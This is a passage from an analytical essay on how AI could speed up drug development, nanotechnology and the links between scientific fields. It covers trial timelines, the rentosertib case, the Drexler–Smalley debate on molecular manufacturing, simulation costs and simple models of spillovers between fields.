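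Nobody knows yet what the system does. NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claims only that the wider system is new. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules, but Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that researchers haven't shown that the enzyme works, let alone edits genes. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" and might lead to a new gene-editing mechanism. CRISPR took 25 years to get from this stage to a gene editor, and another 11 to the first approved medicine.

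### From target to approval

A new drug passes through a series of stages, and different things set the pace of each.

| Stage | What happens | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Researchers pick a protein or gene that may contribute to the disease | Thinking, and the quality of existing data |
| Finding a candidate | Chemists or biologists design, make and test molecules | Thinking at first, then laboratory throughput |
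| Preclinical tests | The best candidates go into cells and animals | Throughput, and how fast cells and animals respond |
| Phase 1 | A small group, often healthy volunteers, takes the drug | Time to watch for side effects |
| Phase 2 | Patients take it, and doctors look for signs of benefit | Recruiting patients, and the course of the disease |
| Phase 3 | A larger trial compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment | The number of patients, and the course of the disease |
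| Approval | A regulator examines the evidence | People and institutions |

Another version of the imaginary ten-year drug programme spends four years before trials and six in trials. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the programme takes 6.4 years. If AI also halves the time in trials, it takes 3.4 years. Both figures are optimistic, because the first four years include experiments on cells and animals that may not go ten times as fast.

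The number of drugs completed each year can rise much more, because laboratories can run many programmes at once, but only once the first new programmes finish. The table assumes that AI increases the number of equally good programmes tenfold on the first day, and that drugs keep arriving at the old rate until the new programmes finish.

| Time from start to approval | New drugs in 5 years | New drugs in 10 years |
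|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years' worth | 10 years' worth |
| 6.4 years | 5 years' worth | 42 years' worth |
| 3.4 years | 19 years' worth | 69 years' worth |
| 1.4 years | 37 years' worth | 87 years' worth |

With six-year trials, a tenfold rise in output doesn't reach even the low end of Amodei's forecast within a decade. With three-year trials, it is well within his range. The last row assumes one-year trials, which he thinks are realistic for drugs that work very well. Even then, five years isn't enough to produce 50 years' worth of new medicines. But he is also predicting scientific progress, which can come long before finished medicines.

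Ten times as many trials would also need ten times as many patients, unless the trials became smaller. Amodei thinks they could, because he blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, and it takes a large study to tell a small benefit from chance. Statistical theory supports him, since the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the benefit. If a drug's average benefit is a fifth of the typical variation between patients, a trial needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the benefit is five times as large, fewer than 20 in each group are enough.

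Small trials are poor at finding rare harms, though. If none of 300 patients has a particular side effect, doctors can be 95 per cent confident only that it affects fewer than about one in 100 people. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, they need 30,000 patients. A bigger benefit also doesn't make a slow disease appear sooner, so a drug meant to prevent dementia in healthy 50-year-olds could need a very long trial even if it worked perfectly.

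Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines as an example of fast trials. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December, so faster design could have saved only days. The trial went quickly partly because so many people were catching the virus that differences between the vaccine and placebo groups soon appeared.

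### Rentosertib

The best evidence on AI and drug development comes from rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. No existing treatment reverses it. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate. The industry average for the early stage is 2.5 to 4 years, according to the developers' account on Springer Nature Communities. Tests in people began 30 months after the project started, according to Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*.

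*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in 71 patients. For 12 weeks, three groups took different doses of rentosertib and a fourth took a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment. The trial mainly tested safety. In the rentosertib groups, 72 to 83 per cent of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 per cent in the placebo group.

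The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. In the 18 patients on the highest dose, this rose by an average of 98 millilitres (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 186). In the 17 on the placebo, it fell by 20 millilitres (interval −116 to 76). The difference between the groups is about 119 millilitres, but a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range from slightly below zero to almost 250. The result is encouraging, but chance could explain it. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes the quality-of-life data as "largely inconclusive".

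Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a much better test, a placebo-controlled trial that should enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. The company reports that the first patient took the drug in September 2026, and that the trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well.

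The first volunteers in the phase 1 trial took rentosertib in early 2022, so approval in late 2029 or 2030 would come about eight years later. Including the 30 months before the trial, the whole programme would take ten or eleven years. Insilico says in *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* (Springer Nature Communities) that conventional drug development often takes more than ten years. AI therefore seems to have shortened the early stage by a year or two but left the total time roughly unchanged.

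Treatment periods account for only about 15 months of those eight years. The phase 2a trial treated each patient for 12 weeks, and the phase 3 trial will treat each for 52. Most of the remaining time goes on planning, raising money, recruiting patients, analysing results and waiting for decisions. Biology doesn't fix the length of these steps, so Amodei's hope for much shorter trials isn't absurd, though AI would have to change how companies, hospitals and regulators work.

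Success with rentosertib would be weak evidence that AI can handle difficult targets, such as proteins that keep changing shape. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes the drug's target, TNIK, as well understood and suggests that the AI method works when a protein has one main shape that a drug can fit.

### Cheaper research, fewer drugs

Drug companies have had decades of rapidly improving research tools, but for most of that time they got worse at producing drugs. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold in total. Over part of the same period, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and chemists learned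 to make and test far more molecules.

They suggest several causes. A new drug has to improve on the old ones, which are often good and cheap, and regulators have become more cautious. Companies may also have relied too heavily on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, which finds many that work in a dish but fail in people. This is a reason to doubt that AI-designed proteins will lead to a large number of new medicines, because AI is speeding up the part of the process that had already become much cheaper.

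The same history also suggests that AI could help most by predicting which drugs will fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach approval. If better predictions raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, the same number of patients and trials would yield twice as many approved drugs. Scannell and Bosley calculated in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that raising the correlation between a laboratory test's results and the results in patients by 0.1 could matter as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules.

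Better prediction may already have helped. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Scannell and others, 2020) reported that the long decline had stopped around 2010 and gave better information about diseases as one reason. Genetic studies, for instance, can show that people born with a less active version of a protein rarely get a certain disease, which is a good reason to try blocking that protein.

AI should get more out of such evidence, and a system that had read every failed trial might avoid repeating many mistakes. But to learn which laboratory tests predict what happens in people, it needs results from people. Those come mostly from trials, and drug companies haven't published all of theirs. Prediction could therefore improve quickly at first, as AI worked through the existing data, and then only as fast as new trials produced results. MacAskill and Moorhouse put computational biology, though not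 drug development, among the fields that would speed up most.

### Harmful results

Faster biology would also make some harmful work easier. Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* that terrorists could use AI to become much more destructive, and biological weapons are an obvious example. For this reason, Anthropic has kept protein design out of general access in its Claude Fable 5 model. The trial by Hong and colleagues is mildly reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but it doesn't cover trained biologists or newer models.

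Mirror life is a more distant danger. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth mostly uses one. A mirror organism would use the other. Nobody has made one, and in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) Adamala and 37 other scientists argued that nobody should make mirror bacteria, because the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to stop them. They thought the ability to make them was at least a decade away and would take large investments, but that estimate assumed research would continue at roughly its present pace.

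Making a dangerous organism would also take laboratory work, so many of the limits on useful biology would apply to it. Clinical trials are an exception, because nobody has to run one before misusing a discovery. In the ten-year programme above, a tenfold speedup cuts the four years before trials to about five months, but patients still wait six more years for the medicine. Faster research could therefore hasten new dangers more than it hastens the treatments for them.

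## Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing

Several COVID-19 vaccines carry RNA into cells inside droplets of fat about 100 nanometres wide, which makes them nanotechnology as well as biotechnology. The zinc oxide particles in some sunscreens and the transistors on a modern chip are also nanotechnology. Manufacturers make all three in bulk. The vaccine droplets form by themselves when manufacturers mix fats and RNA under the right conditions.

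Molecular manufacturing would build large objects by placing molecules at exact positions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, doesn't count carbon nanotubes or shapes folded from DNA as examples, because they don't let anyone program the manufacture of large structures. A forecast that AI will speed up nanotechnology could therefore refer to either better battery materials or a desktop factory.

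Researchers publish a great deal on nanoscale materials and devices but little on factories for molecular manufacturing. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes the field as at an early stage and much of its literature as old and speculative.

### Drexler's design

Drexler worked out the physics of such a factory in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, which he turned into a book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. Chemists usually mix their ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. In Drexler's scheme, called mechanosynthesis, a tool carries a reactive group of atoms to one spot on a workpiece and presses it there until a bond forms. The work happens in a vacuum, so the tool meets nothing else it could react with.

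The main difficulty is heat. At room temperature every part of the machine jitters, and a tool that strays too far could bond to the wrong atom. If the tool behaves like a spring, its typical distance from the intended position, σ, follows from its stiffness:

σ² = kT / s

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the stiffness. At room temperature kT is about 4 × 10^−21 joules, so a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre typically strays by 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart. The chance that the tool is at least that far out of place along a given axis, in either direction, is about 1 in 27 trillion.

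If straying half as far could cause a mistake, the chance of a mistake would rise to about 1 in 6,500. Making the tool four times as stiff would bring it back to 1 in 27 trillion. Because reliability depends so heavily on stiffness, Drexler favoured diamond-like materials, in which strong bonds connect each atom to its neighbours in three dimensions. The tip is the hardest part to stiffen. Drexler estimated that a simple tool for removing hydrogen atoms would have a sideways stiffness of about 6 newtons per metre, and that bracing its base could raise this to 65. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Robert Freitas estimates that rigid machines in a vacuum could position their tools to within about 0.1 nanometres, slightly less than the width of an atom.

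Even rare assembly errors would add up in large products. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes Drexler's minimal assembler, a machine of about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms that could tolerate one error per 100 million operations. If each operation placed one atom, 82 per cent of the machines built at that error rate would be flawless. Drexler expected mature systems to make one error per 10^15 operations. But a kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so at one operation per atom it would still have some 50 billion errors. Large products would need enough spare parts to keep working despite these errors.

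Molecular manufacturing would also need an enormous number of machines. A single machine placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to make one gram, according to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. Making a kilogram in an hour would take about 14 million billion such machines. If each were as light as the minimal assembler, together they would weigh only about 6 grams. Very small machines can also work very fast because their parts travel such short distances.

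*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also describes Drexler's full factory. It takes in a solution of small molecules, sorts them and joins them into tiny parts. Larger and larger machines then combine the parts in ten stages, and after about an hour the factory produces a one-kilogram object measuring about 20 centimetres.

If a machine could build a copy of itself, and each copy could do the same, 54 doublings would be enough to produce all 14 million billion machines. At one doubling a day, that would take less than two months. Building the first self-copying machine would therefore be much harder than building the rest, provided the copies had enough raw material, power and cooling.

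### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known critic of this plan was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", according to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. He argued that an assembler's fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space around a reaction. They would also be too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

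*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler replied to Smalley that his machines had no fingers for holding individual atoms. They would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours. He compared this to the way enzymes work and the way ribosomes assemble proteins in cells.

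Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that a machine relying on them could never make steel, copper or crystalline silicon. Drexler explained that he meant a mechanical factory with conveyors and computers but no enzymes or living cells. Controlling the position of molecules would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules apart.

In his last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, because all the atoms involved have to move in the right way and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. He thought the reactions that would work reliably must form "a very, very short list".

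Smalley was wrong that controlled chemistry needs water. Chemists carry out precise reactions in other liquids every day, and some enzymes keep working in organic solvents. In a 2004 letter included in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had heard of scientists who agreed with Smalley's conclusions, but none willing to endorse this claim about water.

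The objection about the short list is much stronger, because a factory needs a whole set of dependable reactions, including ones that make new tools. Drexler said designers could change the position, the molecules or the groups of atoms around them until they found a reaction that worked. Chemists usually work this way, but that doesn't show how many such reactions exist. Drexler also wrote that his analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny, but in that decade nobody had built the tools needed to test it.

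### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent review. Soon afterwards, at the request of Congress, the National Research Council, which advises the US government, examined whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. In self-assembly, parts jostle until they settle into a stable arrangement, as the droplets in the vaccines do. The council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that it could be used to make materials and moderately complex devices.

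However, simple self-assembly cannot correct errors. If each part has a 99.9 per cent chance of ending up in the right place, an object with 100 parts is flawless about 90 per cent of the time, but an object with 10,000 parts is flawless about once in 22,000 attempts. Complex products need a way to deal with errors, such as removing the bad parts at each stage.

The committee therefore went beyond its original question and considered factories like Drexler's. It accepted that his arguments used established science but found them hard to evaluate, because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such a factory could perform, how fast it would run, how many errors it would make, or which research path would be best. It recommended funding researchers who could run experiments linked to the theory.

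Drexler has since called these recommendations favourable, and the title of Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* states its interpretation. They are right that the committee wanted experiments and didn't declare the factories impossible. But it didn't find them feasible either, and it noted that most scientists in the field thought it too early to predict what such factories could do.

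The committee estimated that if the smallest feature chipmakers could print kept halving every five years, atomic-scale printing would reach factories around 2046. Such printing would allow very fine patterns on a surface, but not a machine that builds solid objects molecule by molecule.

### Possible, reachable and soon

Such machines raise three separate questions: whether they are physically possible, whether anyone can get from today's tools to the first one, and how long that would take. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can assemble products to exact instructions. Nobody has shown that a dry, stiff factory made of diamond-like material could do the same, or that physics forbids one. Even if such a factory is possible, there might be no practical way to build the first one, because its parts seem to require tools that only a similar factory could make.

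The most direct attempt began in the early 2000s, when Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration. They hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. In one set of simulations, the collaboration's researchers studied a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool tended to take the carbon with it when it pulled away, so a version with germanium atoms at its tip failed four times out of five. In a later simulation, the same tool worked every time. The two results are hard to reconcile without an experiment. In the first set of simulations, two of these tools also fused if their tips met, which would be a serious problem in a factory containing huge numbers of them.

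Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised the idea, agreed to try the experiments. His group spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few blurred images of its surface. The diamond was difficult to prepare, and whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, they had to repair the tip on a different material and start again. They then switched to silicon and flipped pairs of atoms back and forth by mechanical force. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet used such a microscope to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

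Later work has addressed part of the problem with tips. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes a method in which specially made molecules on a silicon surface reveal the shape of the tip above them. The molecules can also react with the tip, and the researchers used them repeatedly to pull off hydrogen atoms. This is positional chemistry, but removing a hydrogen atom is one of the simplest operations a factory would need. In *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, proponents accept that "a great many technical challenges" stand in the way of even demonstrating feasibility.

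The slow progress is weak evidence that molecular manufacturing is impossible, because the collaboration had only one experimental group and much less money than it wanted. It is better evidence about how long development might take, because the researchers lost months to practical problems that their calculations hadn't covered.

### Starting with proteins

Drexler had proposed starting with proteins rather than diamond. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), he argued that people who could design proteins could use them to build molecular machines, which could then position reactive molecules precisely. Protein design turned out to be very hard, and the plan stalled for decades.

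Drexler (2024) argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AlphaFold and the AI models that design new proteins have removed this obstacle. Researchers could use designed proteins to build the first crude machines, use those to make stiffer parts, and repeat the process through several generations. Drexler says this chain of developments "remains long". He expects design to be the bottleneck again, in which case better AI could greatly speed up the work.

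Protein designers have made some of the pieces this plan needs. *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (Courbet, Hansen et al., 2022) describes designed proteins that fit together as an axle inside a ring. The ring could sit at several angles around the axle, but the assembly had no motor to turn it in a chosen direction. *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (Lauko, Pellock et al., 2025) reports working enzymes designed from scratch with AI. In the best ones, the protein's backbone matched the intended structure to within 0.1 nanometres on average. An enzyme holds molecules in position while they react, which is close to what a first-generation tool would have to do. However, these enzymes split molecules apart in water, and a factory must also join molecules into large structures.

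Proteins are also soft, because their chains fold mostly through forces tens or hundreds of times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Thermal jitter moves an arm ten times as far if it is a hundredth as stiff. An early protein machine would therefore have to work with larger building blocks, or let the molecules settle into their exact positions by themselves over the last fraction of a nanometre.

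A commenter on *Drexler's Nanotech Software*, an online post about a program for designing molecular machines, wants a theory of why engineered proteins didn't take over industry, rather than more designs for machines that nobody can make. Engineers once hoped that modified enzymes would replace many industrial processes, but companies still use the rare metal iridium to make hydrogen from water. If proteins were too hard to design, AI may have solved much of the problem. If they are too fragile, slow or expensive for factories, this plan would need design software that can overcome those faults too.

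### AI-found materials

AI could help ordinary nanotechnology much sooner, because it does not require a machine that can copy itself. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported 2.2 million predicted crystals and considered about 380,000 of them the most stable. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted crystals independently. But Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

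An automated laboratory in California, the A-Lab, then tried to make materials that computers had predicted. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the results and concluded that the lab hadn't discovered any new materials.

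They found two main problems. The software had often misread the X-ray patterns that show which crystal a sample contains. The predictions also assumed that each kind of atom occupies its own positions in the crystal, but in real samples two metals often share the same positions at random. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known ones with this disorder. The laboratory's leaders replied that a person could analyse the samples more carefully, but that they had set out to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

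The A-Lab did show that robots can run a chemistry laboratory around the clock. But a laboratory that misidentifies its products will choose its next experiments badly, however fast it works. Better AI might well fix this, since chemists found the errors by reanalyzing existing data. Finding out whether a new material is cheap and durable enough to use would still take further tests.

### Simulating machines that nobody has built

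The head of a company trying to build molecular machines argues that AI simulations of a molecular factory won't let researchers skip most of the experiments, because the computation needed for accurate simulation rises too steeply with the size of the system. In the methods he has in mind, it grows as the seventh power of the size, which is roughly the number of electrons in the system, so doubling the size multiplies the computation by 2^7, or 128.

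| How cost grows with size | Cost of a system twice as large | Cost of a system ten times as large | Increase in size with a million times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh power | 128 times | 10 million times | 7 times |
| Fourth power | 16 times | 10,000 times | 32 times |
| Third power | 8 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| In proportion | 2 times | 10 times | 1 million times |

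Faster chips would help very little with the most accurate simulation methods. Suppose the computing power available for chemistry grew 3.75-fold a year, the combined growth in spending and in computing power per dollar that Genewein and colleagues estimate for AI. After ten years it would be about 550,000 times as large, but simulations whose computing requirements grow as the seventh power of system size could handle systems only 6.6 times as big.

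He overstates the problem when he says that methods this accurate could simulate nothing larger than a helium atom. Chemists routinely use CCSD(T), a seventh-power method, on molecules with dozens of atoms. In 2013, Riplinger, Sandhoefer and colleagues applied a version of it to a whole protein of 644 atoms by treating distant electrons more roughly. The exponent also matters less if the difficult part of the system stays small. When a tool forms a bond, perhaps a few dozen atoms near the tip need the most accurate treatment, and faster methods can cover the rest of the arm. He accepts that faster methods work well for large, stiff, slow-moving parts such as gears.

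Learned models are another way to reduce the computation. Researchers train an AI system on many accurate calculations for small groups of atoms, and it then predicts the forces in much larger ones. The computation needed to run such a model grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. The model can still be wrong where its training examples were wrong or didn't resemble the new system. Mechanosynthesis consists largely of breaking and forming bonds, and most large training sets come from a third-power or fourth-power method that is less reliable when bonds break. Even CCSD(T) can fail in such cases.

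The head of the company therefore thinks the deeper problem is a lack of data. AlphaFold was trained on a collection of measured protein shapes, but nothing similar exists for diamond-building reactions because hardly anyone has performed one. An AI system could invent many models that fit the existing data without being able to tell which was right.

However, engineers may not need precise predictions if they leave a wide enough margin. Suppose a tool could cause either the intended reaction or one particular wrong one. At room temperature, the wrong reaction becomes ten times rarer for every extra 1.4 kilocalories per mole of energy it needs. An error rate of one in 100 million therefore requires a gap of about 11 kilocalories per mole between the two reactions. If the model's estimate of that gap could be off by 5 kilocalories per mole, designers could still use it safely by accepting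 only reactions with a predicted gap of at least 16. But they would have to reject many reactions, which might leave something close to Smalley's very short list.

Learned models therefore avoid much of the work, but experiments are still needed. The models could narrow millions of possible tools down to a few dozen worth building. They would have been less useful to Moriarty's group, which had trouble preparing the diamond and keeping the tip intact.

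### How quickly could superintelligence get there?

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could develop Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, because they think it mostly requires thought and don't expect testing to take very long. Algae are already solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and some can double their numbers in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could use ribosomes to make proteins, use those proteins to make more precise tools, and continue until it could build with stronger materials.

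They also explain why living things might be far from the physical limits. Evolution proceeds by small changes that each have to be useful, so it rarely produces a machine that works only once all its parts are in place. An engineer can design the whole machine at once. Their example is an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed on paper in 1998. By his calculation, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. They accept that his exact design might fail, but expect that another would work.

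This is a good argument that machines much better than cells are possible, but not that anyone could build them soon. Algae took billions of years to evolve, and each grows from a cell that already contains ribosomes. An AI could order proteins from a laboratory today, but the later steps need tools that don't exist yet, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't describe those steps in enough detail to estimate how many there are.

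A computational physicist who reviewed the diamond work in 2023 guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if they ever arrived. He thought AI would speed this up but that laboratory work would remain the bottleneck, because someone would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment had failed. One commenter replied that the relevant question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years with a whole country's workers carrying out their instructions. The commenter put the chance that they would build some kind of powerful nanofactory at about 50 per cent, but the chance that it would consist of diamond-like material at only about 5 per cent. The physicist agreed that self-replicating machines more impressive than bacteria were very likely possible, so the two disagreed mainly about how long it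 would take to build them.

In another exchange, one participant imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists thinking for a billion years, with limited computing power and no useful experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40 per cent chance of inventing molecular nanotechnology. The head of the molecular-machine company said they would certainly fail, because they could not determine from what they knew which of their models was right. But a superintelligence with a laboratory could test its models as it went.

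The time needed to develop molecular manufacturing would depend on how many rounds of testing it took and how long each round lasted. Suppose the path ran through five generations of machines, each generation took twenty rounds of building and testing, and each round took three weeks, as protein testing does now. The physical work would take almost six years, even if the thinking took no time. If better models cut the rounds to five per generation, it would take about a year and a half. If each of the original hundred rounds took three months, perhaps because it needed a new instrument, the work would take 25 years. These figures are made up, and real estimates would require working out the later generations in enough detail to count the steps.

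## How progress in one field speeds the others

Fields can speed up together for two reasons. They may have a common cause. The AI systems that write better software could also design proteins and search for battery materials, so several fields would gain researchers in the same year. Fields may also help one another, because each makes tools that the others use.

Suppose a government banned research on nanoscale machines during a technology explosion. If the fields were speeding up only because they shared AI researchers, medical progress would continue as before, and medicine might gain some of the researchers freed by the ban. If medicine relied on nanoscale instruments, the ban would slow it down too.

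AI would have to be good at research in general to speed up all three fields at once. The narrower systems that Cunningham and colleagues consider more likely in the near term would give biologists better software but could do little of the research themselves. The fields would also have to share chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems that do research to work wherever the returns are highest, which at first could well be in AI itself. Biology might therefore get few of the chips at first, even after AI had become good at biological research.

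### Tools that pass between fields

Technologies have long helped one another advance. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips already run better tools for designing chips. Similar links connect different fields. A nanopore sequencer reads DNA by pulling a strand through a protein pore about a nanometre wide. A chip measures how the strand disturbs an electric current, and software turns the measurements into a DNA sequence. Improving the protein, the chip or the software therefore helps people who study genes.

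Computing helps nearly every field. Faster chips let chemists simulate larger groups of atoms, although the increase is very small with the most accurate methods. Biology could help nanotechnology, because designed proteins might hold molecules in place while they react. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that synthetic biologists are learning to engineer parts of the cell's protein-making machinery, which might lead to molecular manufacturing. New materials also help computing. In 2007 Intel began using a hafnium compound as an insulator in its transistors, because the old silicon dioxide layer had become so thin that current leaked through it.

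Some links between fields are very weak in one direction. Biologists depend heavily on computers, but a new cancer drug doesn't help chipmakers make better chips. One-way help speeds up the field that receives it but doesn't create a feedback loop.

AI systems that do research might strengthen the links between fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that an AI system could be an expert in many fields at once and apply insights from one to another. The 2002 report on converging technologies relied on people for this, and few people know even two fields well.

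### How much mutual support adds

Suppose each of two fields grows at a base rate b from its own research, plus a fraction c of the other's growth:

growth of field 1 = b + c × growth of field 2

growth of field 2 = b + c × growth of field 1

Both rates settle at b/(1 − c). Each field grows at twice its base rate if c is 0.5 and at ten times its base rate if c is 0.9. As c approaches 1, the rates increase without limit, because nearly all of the extra growth in each field feeds back to it through the other.

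In this model, mutual support changes the speedup from AI only if AI affects the fields unequally or raises c. If AI makes b ten times as large in both fields and leaves c unchanged, both grow ten times as fast as before, whether c is 0 or 0.9, because the fields were already helping each other before AI arrived. The table assumes that AI raises the base rate tenfold in computing and leaves biology's unchanged.

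| c | Speedup in computing | Speedup in biology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | None |
| 0.1 | 9.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 7 times | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 5.7 times | 5.3 times |

When c is 0.5, biology advances four times as fast, even with no added human or AI biologists. Computing speeds up less than tenfold because part of its growth came from biology, which has sped up less.

These figures assume that each field helps the other equally. If biology gained half of computing's growth but computing gained only a twentieth of biology's, the loop would amplify growth by less than 3 per cent. Biology would still benefit from better computers, but that benefit would do very little to speed up computing.

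The model also leaves out the growing difficulty of research. To include it, the idea production function needs another term, B, for the level of technology in the other field:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β) · B^γ

The exponent γ measures how strongly technology in one field speeds up research in the other. When growth is steady, c equals γ/β, so more severe fishing out (a higher β) weakens mutual support. If β is 2.4, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for the whole economy, c reaches 0.5 only if γ is 1.2. Doubling the level of computing technology would then have to make biological research 2.3 times as fast with the same number of biologists.

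*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition of this kind for a whole network of fields. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

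A little help from other sectors can matter this much if the software loop is already close to sustaining itself. But the evidence is too poor to show whether the loop can sustain itself, so I wouldn't put much weight on the six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, but much of the disagreement is about whether it will.

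### Measuring the spillovers

Research budgets provide a rough estimate of γ. Under the rule from Benjamin Jones (2025), the gain from better machines depends on their share of the budget, so a biology laboratory that spends 30 per cent of its budget on machines would have a γ of about 0.3. Even if all those machines came from one other field, c would be only about 0.13 with β at 2.4. Two fields that helped each other this much would grow about 14 per cent faster than their base rate.

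That estimate is probably too low, because a budget doesn't show the value of free tools, such as published algorithms or AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes. It also understates the value of machines that make a new kind of experiment possible.

Patent citations show which fields draw on which others, but not how much slower a field's progress would have been without that help. A sudden improvement in a tool would be better evidence. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions, biologists studying proteins of unknown shape gained far more than those whose proteins already had a measured shape. Comparing how fast the two groups made discoveries before and after the release could help estimate γ. Researchers would have to repeat this for many tools, because the famous ones are probably more useful than most.

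### What a common cause does to forecasts

Technologies that share a cause are more likely to arrive together than a forecaster would expect from their separate chances. Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 20 per cent chance of happening by some date. Suppose also that a cure for Alzheimer's disease and a factory for molecular manufacturing each have a 50 per cent chance of arriving by then if the explosion happens, and a 2 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each then has an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 11.6 per cent.

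The chance that both technologies arrive is 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.02², or about 5 per cent. A forecaster who treated them as independent would multiply 11.6 per cent by itself and get 1.3 per cent. For three such technologies, the chance that all arrive is 2.5 per cent, 16 times higher than if they were independent. The chance that none arrives is also higher than if they were independent.

News about one technology should also change forecasts for the other. If we learn only that the Alzheimer's cure has arrived, the chance of the molecular factory rises from 11.6 to 43 per cent, because the cure probably came from an intelligence explosion. If the cure came from an ordinary research programme, with no sign of an explosion, the chance of the factory should fall to 2 per cent.

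The calculation assumes that only the explosion connects the technologies. If they also helped advance one another, they would be even more likely to arrive together, though competition for chips and laboratories could make this less likely.

### The industrial explosion

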